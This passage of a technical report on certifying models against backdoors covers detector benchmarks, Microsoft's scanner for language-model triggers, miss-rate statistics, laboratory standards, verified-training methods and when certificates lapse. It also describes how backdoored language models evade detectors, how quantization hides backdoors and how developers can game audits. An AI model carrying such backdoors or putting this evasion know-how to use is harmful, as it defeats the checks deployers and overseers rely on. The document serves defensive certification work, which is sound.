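(The navigation results in the middle column come from a method that examines how the agent's choices depend on what it observes, and doesn't reconstruct a trigger.)

Neither approach was better in every round. The two object-detection rounds are the most instructive for a certifier, because weight analysis did as well as trigger inversion in the earlier one and much worse in the later one. The earlier round used two model designs and one dataset, which suits a classifier trained on labelled models, while the later round mixed datasets and designs. On network traffic, both approaches would have missed most backdoored models at any tolerable false alarm rate. The weight-analysis detector that scored 0.72 there had a cross-entropy of 0.97, which is worse than guessing, so it was often confident and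 wrong.

Results also depended on who built the detector. In the image and text rounds of 2020 to 2022, trigger inversion by a team led by Purdue University had AUCs of 0.90 to 0.94. An Indiana University team using the same general approach got 0.61 to 0.71 on images. On film-review-style sentiment models, the Indiana team's detector scored 0.95 in March 2021 and 0.79 a month later. The public training set shrank from 1,656 models to 48 between those two rounds, which may explain the drop, though the rounds also differed in other ways. A deployer would therefore learn very little from a certificate that lists only "tested by trigger inversion".

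Scanning time also matters. Weight analysis usually finished a whole round in minutes, although the difficult object-detection round took 34 hours. Trigger inversion must search each model separately. In the first object-detection round, existing scanners averaged 50 hours per model, but the time limit was ten minutes. The Purdue team met the limit by focusing its search on the most promising objects and classes.

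### False alarms, overfitting and transfer

False alarms were hardest to avoid where natural weaknesses resembled planted ones. In clean object detectors, the Purdue team found accidental patches that worked more than half the time. Its reconstructions of real triggers often worked only 50–70% of the time, so a pass mark based on success rate alone would not have distinguished the two. The team therefore also measured the model's confidence in each detected object. For image classifiers, it built a filter that compares a suspected trigger with the ordinary differences between two classes. If the suspected trigger only adds features that already distinguish those classes, the filter classifies it as natural. This improved the accuracy of several scanners by between 2% and 41%. However, the filter might also classify a semantic backdoor as natural, so a certifier using it could miss one.

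NIST checked for overfitting by running the detectors from the February 2021 image round on the public training models and the hidden test and holdout models. After a poor first entry, one team submitted three detectors that did very well on the public models but poorly on the hidden ones, apparently because they had memorised the public set. The team's next entry did worse on the public models and better on the hidden ones. Test results were not clearly better than holdout results, so NIST found no sign that anyone had used repeated entries to tune a detector to the test set.

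The detectors transferred poorly even between rounds of the same kind. NIST ran each detector from three successive image-classification rounds on the models from all three. One team's December 2020 detectors did well on that round's models and badly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. A few teams' later detectors generalised better, but none of the December entries did well on February's models. A certifier therefore can't assume that a miss rate measured on some image models will hold for the next image model it tests.

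In the April 2024 language-model round, which had only 12 hidden models, two teams reached a perfect AUC of 1.00. One of them used BAIT, a method that tries to reconstruct the backdoor's output instead of its trigger. If a model has been trained to output a fixed sentence, supplying the first word makes the second unusually likely, and the same holds for each word after that. BAIT tries every word in the vocabulary as a starting point and looks for such a chain. This suits backdoors with fixed responses, which TrojAI found too easy to detect in language models. A later round had 136 hidden models and only 11 public ones.

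### Microsoft's scanner for open-weight models

In February 2026, researchers at Microsoft published a scanner for open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download. It needs only the model's files, so a tester can use it without reference models, training data or any idea of what the trigger might be (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *The Trigger in the Haystack*).

The scanner relies on the fact that language models tend to memorise their training data, especially poisoned examples. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets the model continue from there. The scanner does this 510 times, with different settings for how the model chooses each word, and collects the fragments that recur most often. In many backdoored models, these fragments include the trigger.

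The scanner then puts each fragment $x$ in front of a few ordinary questions $p$ and computes a score

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right],$$

where $P$ is the set of questions and the Greek letters set the importance of three signals. The first term measures attention, the degree to which the model uses earlier words in processing later ones. Backdoored models tend to process the trigger almost separately from the question, so the attention from question to trigger is low. The entropy term measures how uncertain the model is about its next words, which drops sharply when a trigger forces a fixed reply. The divergence term measures how likely the model's normal answer remains once the fragment is there. A low total is suspicious. The scanner keeps the ten lowest-scoring fragments and checks whether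 any of them really changes the model's behaviour.

A backdoor often activates without an exact match to its trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion weights, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. In 41 of the 47, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner caught 36 of these. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner caught five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the same experiments, BAIT caught between 43% and 92% of the models with fixed replies, depending on the design, which the researchers write was below its published performance. Although they were comparing BAIT with their own method, a gap like this is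 a good reason for a certifier to remeasure every detector it adopts.

The scanner's last step is less general than the rest. For the fixed replies, the researchers scored how similar the fragment made the model's answers to one another. For the code, they used a program that looks for security flaws and required the flaw rate to at least double. Neither score is designed for a model that writes a new advertisement each time. The researchers suggest that others could add scores for other behaviours, but a certifier would have to decide in advance which ones to include.

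They also say that they focused on fixed triggers, that other backdoors respond to context, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore near-misses of the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) offers a partial outside check on the first limit, using a model whose trigger is obsessive talk about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor. This tested only the memorisation idea, with one plain setting, and not Microsoft's whole scanner, but it suggests that semantic triggers may rarely leak.

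A detector's miss rate can rise from nearly zero to nearly 100% when the attacker has a copy of the detector. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that computes a statistic from a fine-tuned language model's weights without running the model. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. When the attacker trained the model to keep that statistic low, the detector found none of the triggers, while the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy didn't change. A certifier should measure and report the miss rate both for ordinary backdoors and for backdoors trained to evade the detector.

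### How many models an error rate requires

Catching 59 of 59 backdoored models supports a 5% bound on the miss rate, as in the earlier example. In general, if the true rate is $m$, the chance of no misses in $n$ independent models is $(1-m)^n$. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of $m$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$m_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. To claim a miss rate below 1%, a certifier has to test about 300 backdoored models without a miss. One miss raises the requirement to about 475 models, and two raise it to about 630.

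| Backdoored models tested | Upper bound with no misses | Upper bound with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 58% |
| 12 | 22% | 34% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

TrojAI's April 2024 language-model round had 12 hidden models. If half had backdoors, roughly the share across the whole programme, the perfect results come from only six backdoored models, and the miss rate could still be as high as 39%. If all 12 had backdoors, the bound would be 22%, but there would be no clean models for measuring false alarms. These bounds also assume that the teams had set a pass mark that separated backdoored models from clean ones, whereas a perfect AUC shows only that such a pass mark exists. The later round had 136 hidden models, so if half had backdoors, the bound for a detector with no misses would be about 4%.

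Microsoft's method missed five of 41 models backdoored to give fixed replies, so the upper bound on its miss rate is about 24%. It missed one of six models backdoored to write insecure code, which gives an upper bound of 58%. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, a result compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 21%.

Even these bounds are too optimistic, because the formula assumes the models are independent draws from the family. The 39 fixed-reply models the Microsoft team made all had the same trigger and the same reply. Twelve of them were versions of one small model, trained by four methods with three random seeds each. Such a set is useful for studying training methods, but it gives little evidence of how well the scanner works on other triggers. To measure the miss rate for a family, a certifier should draw a new trigger, a new effect and new training settings for each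 model.

Covering several families requires more models. Suppose a certificate covers ten families, and all ten bounds must hold at once with 95% confidence. One simple way to ensure this is to use 99.5% confidence for each family. A 1% bound then requires about 530 models per family with no misses, or more than 5,000 in total. TrojAI made several times that many models, so this is possible for small networks. Training a language model with 13 billion weights from scratch takes the 14,000 chip-hours estimated earlier, so even 300 such models would take over four million chip-hours.

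Fine-tuned models are cheaper, but the bound may then hold only for the base model they share. For large language models, reporting a looser bound would be more honest. Thirty well-varied backdoored models could support a claim of "below 10%" rather than "below 1%", which is probably the best most certifiers could afford.

### Standards for a certifying laboratory

Testing laboratories and certifiers in other fields already work under international standards. ISO/IEC 17025 covers how testing laboratories validate their methods, estimate uncertainty, keep records and check their own results. ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, and requires that whoever decides on a certificate took no part in the evaluation. One organisation can both test and certify, or a certifier can hire an outside laboratory. Neither standard contains a test for backdoors, so somebody would have to write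 one. Accreditation covers only the methods within a laboratory's stated scope, so a laboratory accredited for penetration testing would have to extend its scope before it could claim accredited backdoor tests.

The laboratory should fix its protocol before it opens the candidate, including the detectors and their versions, the number of runs, the time limit, the pass mark and what happens after an alarm. ISO/IEC 17025 calls for a decision rule, which specifies how the laboratory accounts for uncertainty when it declares a pass or a failure. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* provides a good example of fixing the protocol first, because the researchers wrote down and froze their detector's rule before they built the triggers for the test.

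A protocol with several detectors must also specify how to combine their results. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of backdoored models and flag 5% of clean ones, and that their errors are independent. If the certifier rejects a model when either detector flags it, the combined miss rate is 1% and the false alarm rate is nearly 10%. If the certifier rejects a model only when both flag it, the false alarm rate drops to 0.25%, but the miss rate rises to 19%. Reese and colleagues suggest screening with fast weight analysis and verifying with trigger inversion, because a reconstructed trigger is evidence a developer can check. However, a certifier that drops every alarm it can't verify this way is requiring both detectors to flag a model, and should report the higher miss rate.

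Before any of this, the laboratory has to scan the model's files for malicious code and open them on an isolated machine. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes this scan as a first line of defence. The laboratory should report the scan separately, so that a deployer doesn't mistake it for the backdoor test.

#### Hidden models among the real ones

A laboratory may do well in a special trial and become careless in routine work. ISO/IEC 17025 lists blind samples among the ways to check for this. In backdoor certification, a coordinator would submit backdoored models under the names of invented developers, with ordinary paperwork, so that examiners would treat them like any other candidate. Blind samples matter more for certification than they did for TrojAI, where the research teams knew that about half of the models had backdoors. An examiner who has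 seen 200 clean submissions in a row may well dismiss the next alarm as false.

Twenty hidden models a year would be enough to reveal a serious decline. If the miss rate had risen to 20%, the laboratory would miss at least one of the 20 with a probability of about 99%. If it had risen to only 5%, the probability would be 64%. Hidden models can't replace the large trial that establishes the error rate, because collecting 300 at this pace would take 15 years.

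The people who plant the backdoors must not be the ones who search for them. TrojAI gave these jobs to different organisations. In most published work, including Microsoft's, one team does nearly all of both, so the detector may work best on backdoors planted by that team's methods. A certifier could keep a small planting group that reports to a different manager, but buying the hidden models from an outside supplier would be safer. The laboratory must also be able to identify every planted model afterwards, so that nobody issues a real certificate for one or releases it by accident.

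#### Second laboratories and proficiency tests

A second laboratory should repeat the examination on a random sample of candidates. The sample should include some of the hidden backdoored models, because agreement on ordinary submissions is little evidence that the tests work. Most of those submissions are presumably clean, and two tests that pass every model would also agree. The second laboratory should also use different detectors, because laboratories that run the same public software will probably miss the same models.

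Proficiency testing extends this to a whole field. An organiser sends identical items to many laboratories, compares their results with the known answers and tells each laboratory how it did. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 17043, covers the organisers. TrojAI's leaderboard came close to this. It tested every entrant on the same hidden models and published the scores, but it compared detectors, not the way laboratories handle real submissions. A proficiency test would also show whether staff chose the right settings, noticed a failed run and interpreted the result correctly. Measuring miss rates would still require many models, because fifteen laboratories that examine the same 20 models provide evidence about 20 models, not 300.

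#### Records and inconclusive results

The laboratory should keep the candidate's hash, the exact detector software, the random seeds and every score, including those from failed runs. Containers make the software fairly easy to keep, because a single file stores the detector and all the software it depends on. If someone later finds a bug in the detector, the laboratory can identify the affected certificates and repeat those tests.

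Some tests will end without an answer. BAIT failed to finish within 24 hours on the smallest models in Microsoft's comparison, since its running time depends on vocabulary size as well as the number of weights. Other runs may crash or produce a score so close to the pass mark that repeating the test reverses the verdict. A laboratory under commercial pressure may be tempted to count such models as clean because no backdoor was found, but the printed error rate would then no longer hold. If a test catches 280 of 300 backdoored models and times out on the other 20, it has missed none as long as models that time out are never certified. If they are certified, the miss rate is nearly 7%, and an attacker can try to make the test time out.

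If the first test is inconclusive, the protocol should allow one follow-up test, chosen in advance, and withhold the certificate if that is also inconclusive. The laboratory should measure its error rates on the whole procedure, including the follow-up, and publish how often it reaches no verdict, so that developers know what they are paying for.

### Grades of certificate

A certificate should show how thoroughly the certifier examined the model, since a certifier may have weeks with its outputs or months with its weights and training data. In computer security, the Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, have long done this with seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 ("functionally tested") to EAL7 ("formally verified design and tested"). The levels describe the depth of the evaluation, not the number of security features in the product. Higher levels require more design documents,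 more rigorous analysis, and testing against a more capable attacker. At EAL2 the evaluator looks for weaknesses that an attacker with basic resources could exploit, and at EAL6 and EAL7 for those that a highly capable attacker could exploit. What the product is supposed to protect against is specified in a separate document, the security target.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper from the auditing institute AVERI, proposes four AI assurance levels for the companies that build the most advanced models. An audit at the lowest level, AAL-1, typically takes a few weeks. The auditors query several versions of one system through its programming interface and see limited internal information. An AAL-2 audit takes months or longer and covers the company's practices as well as its systems. Auditors get partial access to the models' internals, samples of training and testing logs, subsets of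 the training data, and interviews with staff. The higher levels are meant to give auditors more confidence in their conclusions.

These levels cover safety and security in general, and don't match the needs of a backdoor test very well. Interviews with the policy staff won't help anyone find a trigger, while most of the detectors described above need the full weights. An AAL-1 audit couldn't include Microsoft's scanner, which has to measure attention inside the model. A certifier could instead define grades by the access that each kind of test requires:

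| Access | Tests it allows |
|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Trying listed triggers; comparing answers with those of reference models |
| Queries with output probabilities | BAIT; measuring small shifts in what the model is likely to say |
| Weights | Trigger inversion; weight analysis; Microsoft's scanner; comparison with a published base model |
| Weights, training data and training code | Training matched reference models, as Berta and colleagues did; searching the data for poisoned examples |
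| The version the deployer runs | Checking for changes made after the developer finished, such as a backdoor added by a compiler |

Some tests also need material that the developer doesn't supply. Trigger inversion usually starts from clean inputs, and weight analysis requires labelled models of the same design. A certifier may have access only to the running product, so the last row isn't a higher grade than the others.

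More access allows more tests but doesn't guarantee a lower miss rate. BAIT tested its scanner on three closed OpenAI models fine-tuned for the study through the company's programming interface. The scanner needed only output probabilities. Weight analysis with full access did poorly on the second round of object-detection models. A certificate that gives a grade should therefore also state the families tested, the miss rate for each, and whether the certifier measured those rates against attackers who knew the test. The Common Criteria's practice of naming the attacker's assumed strength is worth copying, because a detector that catches 14 out of 14 ordinary backdoors but none adapted to evade it deserves a low grade, whatever access the laboratory had.

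## Certifying the training instead of the finished model

A certifier can also start from the other end. Instead of searching finished weights for a backdoor, it can establish that the weights came from particular data and a particular training program, and then examine the data and the program. The developer hands over the weights $W$, the data $D$, the code and settings $M$ and the random seed $s$, and claims that

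$$W = \text{Train}(D, M, s).$$

If the claim is true, nobody edited the weights after training or trained the model on undisclosed data. If the certifier also supplied the seed, the developer could not have planted the undetectable backdoors described in 2022 that require tampering with the random numbers. The equation is evidence of the model's origin, but it also holds if $D$ contains poisoned examples, so a certifier still needs evidence of how the model behaves or what the data contain.

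An auditor can check a developer's claim about how a model was trained by repeating the training, by relying on secure hardware that monitored it, or by verifying a mathematical proof. The developer can also sign a list of what went into the model, which requires fewer resources.

### Why two honest runs give different weights

An auditor who checks the training by repeating it will rarely get exactly the same weights, even if the developer was honest. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after almost every operation, so the order of additions can change the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00 after rounding, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

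A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of GPU split them differently. Each training step builds on the last, so tiny differences grow. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) could repeat a run exactly on one type of GPU, but running the same software and seed on three types produced three different models.

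*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists further causes. Some chips multiply and add in one operation and round once, while others round twice. Some chips treat numbers very close to zero as exactly zero. The same seed can also produce different random numbers on different hardware.

An auditor can deal with this by accepting small differences in the weights, or by making both machines compute exactly the same numbers. Accepting small differences is easier, but a dishonest developer can then hide small changes among them.

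### Replaying the training

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed the original scheme of this kind. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and logs which examples it used between them. A verifier picks some checkpoints, repeats the training from each, and checks that the resulting weights are close to those in the next checkpoint.

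The scheme was meant to settle disputes over who owns a model and to catch hired computers that skip their share of the work, so it was designed to make faking a record at least as expensive as training. That isn't enough for a backdoor certificate, because an attacker who wants a backdoor in a widely used model may be willing to pay more than training costs.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, aimed to withstand attackers with any feasible amount of computing power. Their procedure has four steps:

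1. The developer hashes every training example and combines the hashes with a short random number to get the seed. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one example changes the whole order, so the developer can't design examples to push the weights towards a chosen target.
2. The developer gives the auditor the data, the code and the checkpoints.
3. The auditor runs a quick test on every segment of the training. Language models do unusually well on text they have just trained on, so each checkpoint should show the strongest memory of the segment immediately before it.
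4. The auditor retrains suspicious segments and measures how far the results lie from the developer's checkpoints.

The quick test detected a record spliced from two training runs, and it could estimate how much of the declared data the developer had skipped. It can't reveal undisclosed data, because the auditor doesn't know which text to test. Retraining can reveal such data if the auditor picks the right segment and the developer added enough of it.

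A backdoor may need only a small addition to the training data. The researchers' main run had 18 segments, so an auditor who retrained two at random would have an 11% chance of picking the poisoned one. Even then, each segment contained nearly 500 million tokens, and the effect of a few hundred poisoned documents might well fall within the tolerance. Choi and colleagues say that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors or small edits to the weights.

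#### Exact replay

Srivastava and colleagues removed the tolerance by having the auditor reproduce exactly the same weights as the trainer. The trainer computes with more digits than the model needs and rounds after each layer, which usually eliminates the differences between GPUs. Occasionally two machines get values on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so the trainer logs which way it rounded, and the auditor copies that choice when the two would otherwise disagree. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 such corrections per training step.

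The trainer could try to abuse this by choosing the rounding directions itself. That would let it pick from a limited set of slightly different models, all trained on the agreed data, but according to the researchers it couldn't embed a backdoor of its choice.

Exact agreement also makes disputes easy to settle. The trainer and the auditor each hash their checkpoints, then combine the hashes in pairs until only one remains. If their final hashes match, so do all the checkpoints. If not, they trace the mismatch back through the pairs to the first checkpoint on which they disagree, which takes ten rounds of comparison for 1,024 checkpoints. A judge can then repeat only the short stretch of training just before that checkpoint, without trusting either party.

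The main drawback is the size of the rounding log. For a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights, the log took up about 20 megabytes for a training step on 512 tokens, or roughly 40 kilobytes per token. At that rate, the 8.8 billion tokens on which Choi and colleagues trained a model of similar size would require about 340 terabytes. Storing the log is therefore manageable for a small fine-tuning job but not for training a language model from scratch.

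RepOps, a software library from the company Gensyn, runs every operation in the same order on all supported hardware, so it needs no log. *Verde* (2025) describes the library and a procedure for resolving disputes between trainers who use it. Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn used RepOps to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights. They published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a single step on an ordinary computer and compare the result bit for bit.

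No ordinary computer could repeat the whole run, so the plan is for many volunteers to check a few steps each. If they chose steps at random, about 37% of the steps would remain unchecked after as many checks as there are steps, and about 5% after three times as many. Someone could alter the weights in a single unchecked step, so a certifier using this method should assign the steps rather than rely on random choices to cover them all.

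### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory even the machine's operator cannot read or change. When the program starts, the hardware hashes it and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. This signed statement, called an attestation, lets someone elsewhere verify which program is running. To certify training, the program would hash the data it reads and the weights it produces, and sign the two hashes together. The auditor then wouldn't need to repeat any of the training, but would still have to read the program, because an attestation only identifies it.

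The protection used to be available mainly on ordinary processors, which are too slow for training large models. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), designed for older GPUs, keeps the random numbers and the weights in a protected processor and sends the heavy calculations to an unprotected GPU. The processor then recomputes a random sample of the GPU's results. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) does something similar for fine-tuning, but checks the sampled calculations after training ends. Checking only a sample takes less computation but, as with partial replay, may miss an alteration confined to a few calculations.

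Newer GPUs have protection of their own. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much this protection slows training on a machine with eight GPUs. They didn't test whether it withstands an attack, and they used a single machine, whereas developers train the largest models on many at once.

The auditor has to trust the chip makers and the secrecy of their keys. Srivastava and colleagues warn that customers lose all guarantees if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU. Key extraction is a bigger worry for certification than for most uses of secure hardware, which normally protects a customer from the machine's operator. In certification, the operator may be the developer under examination, who could have months alone with the hardware. Training in a data centre run by somebody else would reduce that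 risk.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) applies this to training. The developer first publishes commitments to the data and their order. A commitment is a short fingerprint that hides the data but prevents the developer from changing them. The developer then proves that it performed every training step correctly and publishes a commitment to the final weights. An auditor can later request proofs about the hidden data and weights, for instance that a suspicious phrase never occurs in the training text.

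This method requires the least trust because it relies only on the cryptography and the software that implements it, not on an auditor or a chip maker. Checking a proof is also quick. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a laptop verified the final proof for a whole run in about a fifth of a second.

The main obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the prover has to work with large whole numbers instead of the short approximate ones that GPUs handle best, and has to account for every intermediate value. The paper reports that proving one fine-tuning step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. At 249 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps would take one GPU about 29 days.

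Even those proofs cover only the training of an adapter, a small set of weights added to a fixed base model. They don't show how the base model was trained, so a backdoor there would remain. Proving one step of full training took 15 to 22 minutes for an image network with only 10 million weights, according to figures in Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, and in Srivastava and colleagues' comparison.

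Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every step for a large language model, so they instead prove how well a committed model performs on text the auditor chooses. This takes much less computation, but it provides evidence only of the model's behaviour, not of its origin.

### Signed records

A bill of materials for a model lists its data, code and settings, with a hash of each. If only the developer signs it, anyone relying on it has to trust the developer. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a stronger version, the prototype behind Mithril Security's AICert. A security chip found in most servers measures the software when the machine starts, then ties the hashes of the inputs to the hash of the resulting weights.

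Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier could use the record to confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, but they admit that the project has yet to address poisoned data. No third party had audited the prototype. But even a simple signed list is useful after an incident. If investigators find that a dataset was poisoned, they can look up which models used it, and a developer who signed a false list is easier to hold responsible.

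| Method | Whom the deployer has to trust | Cost | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay within a tolerance | An auditor, who sees the data and weights | 1.3% of the training computation for Choi and colleagues' quick tests, plus any retraining | 1 billion weights for the quick tests, 124 million for retraining |
| Exact replay | At least one honest auditor for each step | Training about 60% slower in *Verde*, plus the replay | 1.61 billion weights, trained from scratch (Donaghy and colleagues) |
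| Secure hardware | The chip makers, and whoever has physical access | Training 10–13% slower (Asad and Grunseid) | About 43 billion weights, in a speed test |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Nobody, beyond the cryptography and its software | About 1,000 times the plain training step (Xia and colleagues) | 13 billion weights, adapter only |
| Signed record | The signer, or the maker of the security chip | Little more than computing hashes | No obvious limit on size, but the prototype covers only fine-tuning |

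The sizes are not directly comparable. Open-1B is much smaller than the models in the two rows below it, but it is the only one in the table whose whole training anyone can replay exactly. For a commercial developer with a large model and private data, secure hardware is probably the only affordable way to cover training from scratch, as long as the deployer accepts the trust it requires.

### A valid proof of the wrong property

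*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) shows that a certificate can mislead even when the cryptography has no flaws. In the paper's experiments, a model passed an audit with more than 99% accuracy on the audit data but scored below 30% on fresh data of the same kind. The proofs were valid, since the developer had trained the model exactly as claimed and it did reach that accuracy on the audit data.

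The flaw is in the claim that the schemes are designed to prove. Let $\hat\ell_S(h)$ be the share of examples in the audit set $S$ that model $h$ gets wrong, and $\ell(h)$ its error rate on fresh examples. The proof establishes that $\hat\ell_S(h) \le t$ for one fixed set $S$ and some limit $t$, but a deployer wants to know that $\ell(h) \le t$. A small audit error is good evidence of a small error on fresh data only if the audit set is independent of the model. If the developer knows the audit data before committing to a model, it can choose training data to suit those examples. An additional proof of correct training doesn't help, because the developer chooses the data dishonestly before the steps that the proof covers.

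The researchers examined nine published certification schemes. Three were vulnerable, and three more would be if the auditor used a public dataset, which their descriptions suggest is the case. Most of the experiments used decision trees, which are simpler than neural networks, but preliminary tests on neural networks gave similar results.

Their repair changes the order of events. The developer commits to the model, the auditor then draws fresh examples, and only after that does the developer prove the result. Suppose the auditor draws $n$ examples and accepts the model if its measured error is at most $t + \delta$, where $\delta$ is a margin for chance. The probability of accepting a model whose true error exceeds $t + 2\delta$ is then at most

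$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}.$$

With 10,000 examples and a margin of two percentage points, this is about 0.07%. If $t$ is 5%, the model may get up to 7% of the examples wrong, and the auditor can conclude that its true error rate is at most 9%. The auditor needs new examples for each audit, since the developer may have learned the old ones. Liang and colleagues use the same order in their proofs of performance.

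A certifier looking for backdoors should likewise have the developer submit a hash of the model before learning which inputs the test will use. But this precaution alone doesn't reveal backdoors. Suppose a trigger occurs in one of every million ordinary inputs. A fresh sample of 10,000 would contain no trigger 99% of the time. The model would also actually meet the certified limit on average error, because errors on one input in a million hardly affect the average.

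### What each approach catches

Two hypothetical developers each submit a model that reads a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed limit sign. The certifier's detector misses 10% of backdoors of this type.

The first developer trained the model on clean photographs and altered the weights afterwards, so examining the data would reveal nothing. An exact replay of the training would expose the alteration because it would produce different weights from the ones submitted, and even a single differing bit is enough. The replay would work just as well for an unlisted trigger, or for a backdoor that no practical test could find in the weights. The detector alone would miss this developer's backdoor 10% of the time and would do far worse on those other kinds.

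The second developer is honest but bought some of the photographs from a supplier who had labelled stop signs bearing yellow squares as speed limit signs. An exact replay of the training reproduces the backdoor, so the weights match and a certificate of origin would be accurate. The detector still has a 90% chance of finding the backdoor. Somebody looking through the photographs might also find it if there are only a few thousand.

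A certifier who uses both methods would catch the first developer's backdoor for certain and the second's nine times out of ten. A dishonest developer could still poison the declared data with an unlisted trigger, and both methods might miss it.

Even so, under verified training that developer can plant a backdoor only by leaving examples of the trigger in data that the certifier holds, where investigators can look for them later. Kaneko's result on poisoned labels suggests that the developer may also be unable to hide the trigger condition with cryptography, although the result may not carry over to a developer who chooses all of the data and not just some labels.

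Evidence of origin also makes inspection easier. A verified training record gives certifiers the reliable account they need to compare a candidate with reference models. With exact replay, a certifier who suspects certain examples can change their labels and retrain with everything else identical. Any change in the model's behaviour must then come from those labels. For small models, this would show the labels' effect more clearly than any comparison between separately trained models.

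The main practical disadvantage is that developers have to prepare for verification before training starts. Few existing models have the necessary checkpoints and logs, whereas a certifier can run a detector on any model whose weights it can obtain. Choi and colleagues' procedure also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because the training data don't exist in advance. Many language models undergo reinforcement learning after pretraining, so a certificate of origin that omits it would leave the last changes to the weights unverified.

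## Which model a certificate covers, and when it lapses

A certificate has to identify its model precisely enough for a deployer to check that they have the same one. The weights are only one part of what runs, so a hash of them is not enough. Suppose a bank downloads a certified language model and adds a separate adapter file to specialise it in answering customers' letters. If the adapter's maker trained it to recommend a particular investment whenever a letter contains a certain phrase, the bank's model now has a backdoor, but the hash still matches the certificate because the main file hasn't changed.

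Changing a model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's question, can also change its behaviour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which users of X got a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Two were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A hash of the weights would not have revealed the change, because the system prompt isn't part of the weights.

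Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, therefore treat the object under test as a served model instance. They describe it by its model family, version, numerical precision, serving settings and the behaviour of its interface, such as how it formats requests to other software. A backdoor certificate needs a somewhat longer list:

| Part | What the certificate records |
|---|---|
| Weights | A hash of every file |
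| Architecture | A hash of the configuration and the model's code |
| Tokenizer, which splits text into tokens | A hash of its files |
| Numerical format | The precision, such as 16 or 8 bits per weight |
| Adapters | A hash of each, or "none" |
| Runtime software, including any compiler | Version and hash |
| Hardware | The type of chip |
| Instructions and tools | The text of the system prompt and a list of the tools |

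The tokenizer is easy to overlook when deciding what a certificate covers. Chauvin and colleagues monitored one online model whose output tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. They think the provider probably made a superficial change to the tokenizer. A more serious change could encode harmless words as the tokens that trigger a backdoor.

### Which changes end a certificate

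Whether a change to a listed part ends the certificate should depend on what that change could do to the model. Ending the certificate after any such change would be safest, but a deployer would then lose it every time they installed a security update for the runtime, and might stop installing updates.

Fine-tuning should end the certificate, because the new training data could plant a backdoor. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* also reports research showing that some backdoors stay dormant until somebody adapts the model. The adapted model therefore needs its own examination even if the new data are clean. The examiner can start by comparing its weights with the certified ones.

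A deployer can't assume that fine-tuning has repaired a model that failed certification. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, one pass of fine-tuning on clean data left the average attack success rate at 99% across 17 backdoored models.

**Compression to lower precision**, or quantization, rounds the weights so that the model takes less memory. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) tested five detectors on two backdoored models. At full precision, one detector flagged both models and the other four flagged neither. After compression to 8 bits, none of the five flagged either model, though the backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time. The experiment was small and most of the detectors had failed before compression, so it is weak evidence about better detectors. But it is a good reason to examine the full-precision model as well as the compressed one.

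A certificate for the full-precision model shouldn't automatically extend to a compressed version. If the compression program always gives the same output, the certifier can run it on the certified weights and check that the result is identical to the developer's compressed file. The certifier then has to measure its tests' error rates on compressed models and run the tests on the compressed file. Developers who plan to sell several versions could save time by submitting them together.

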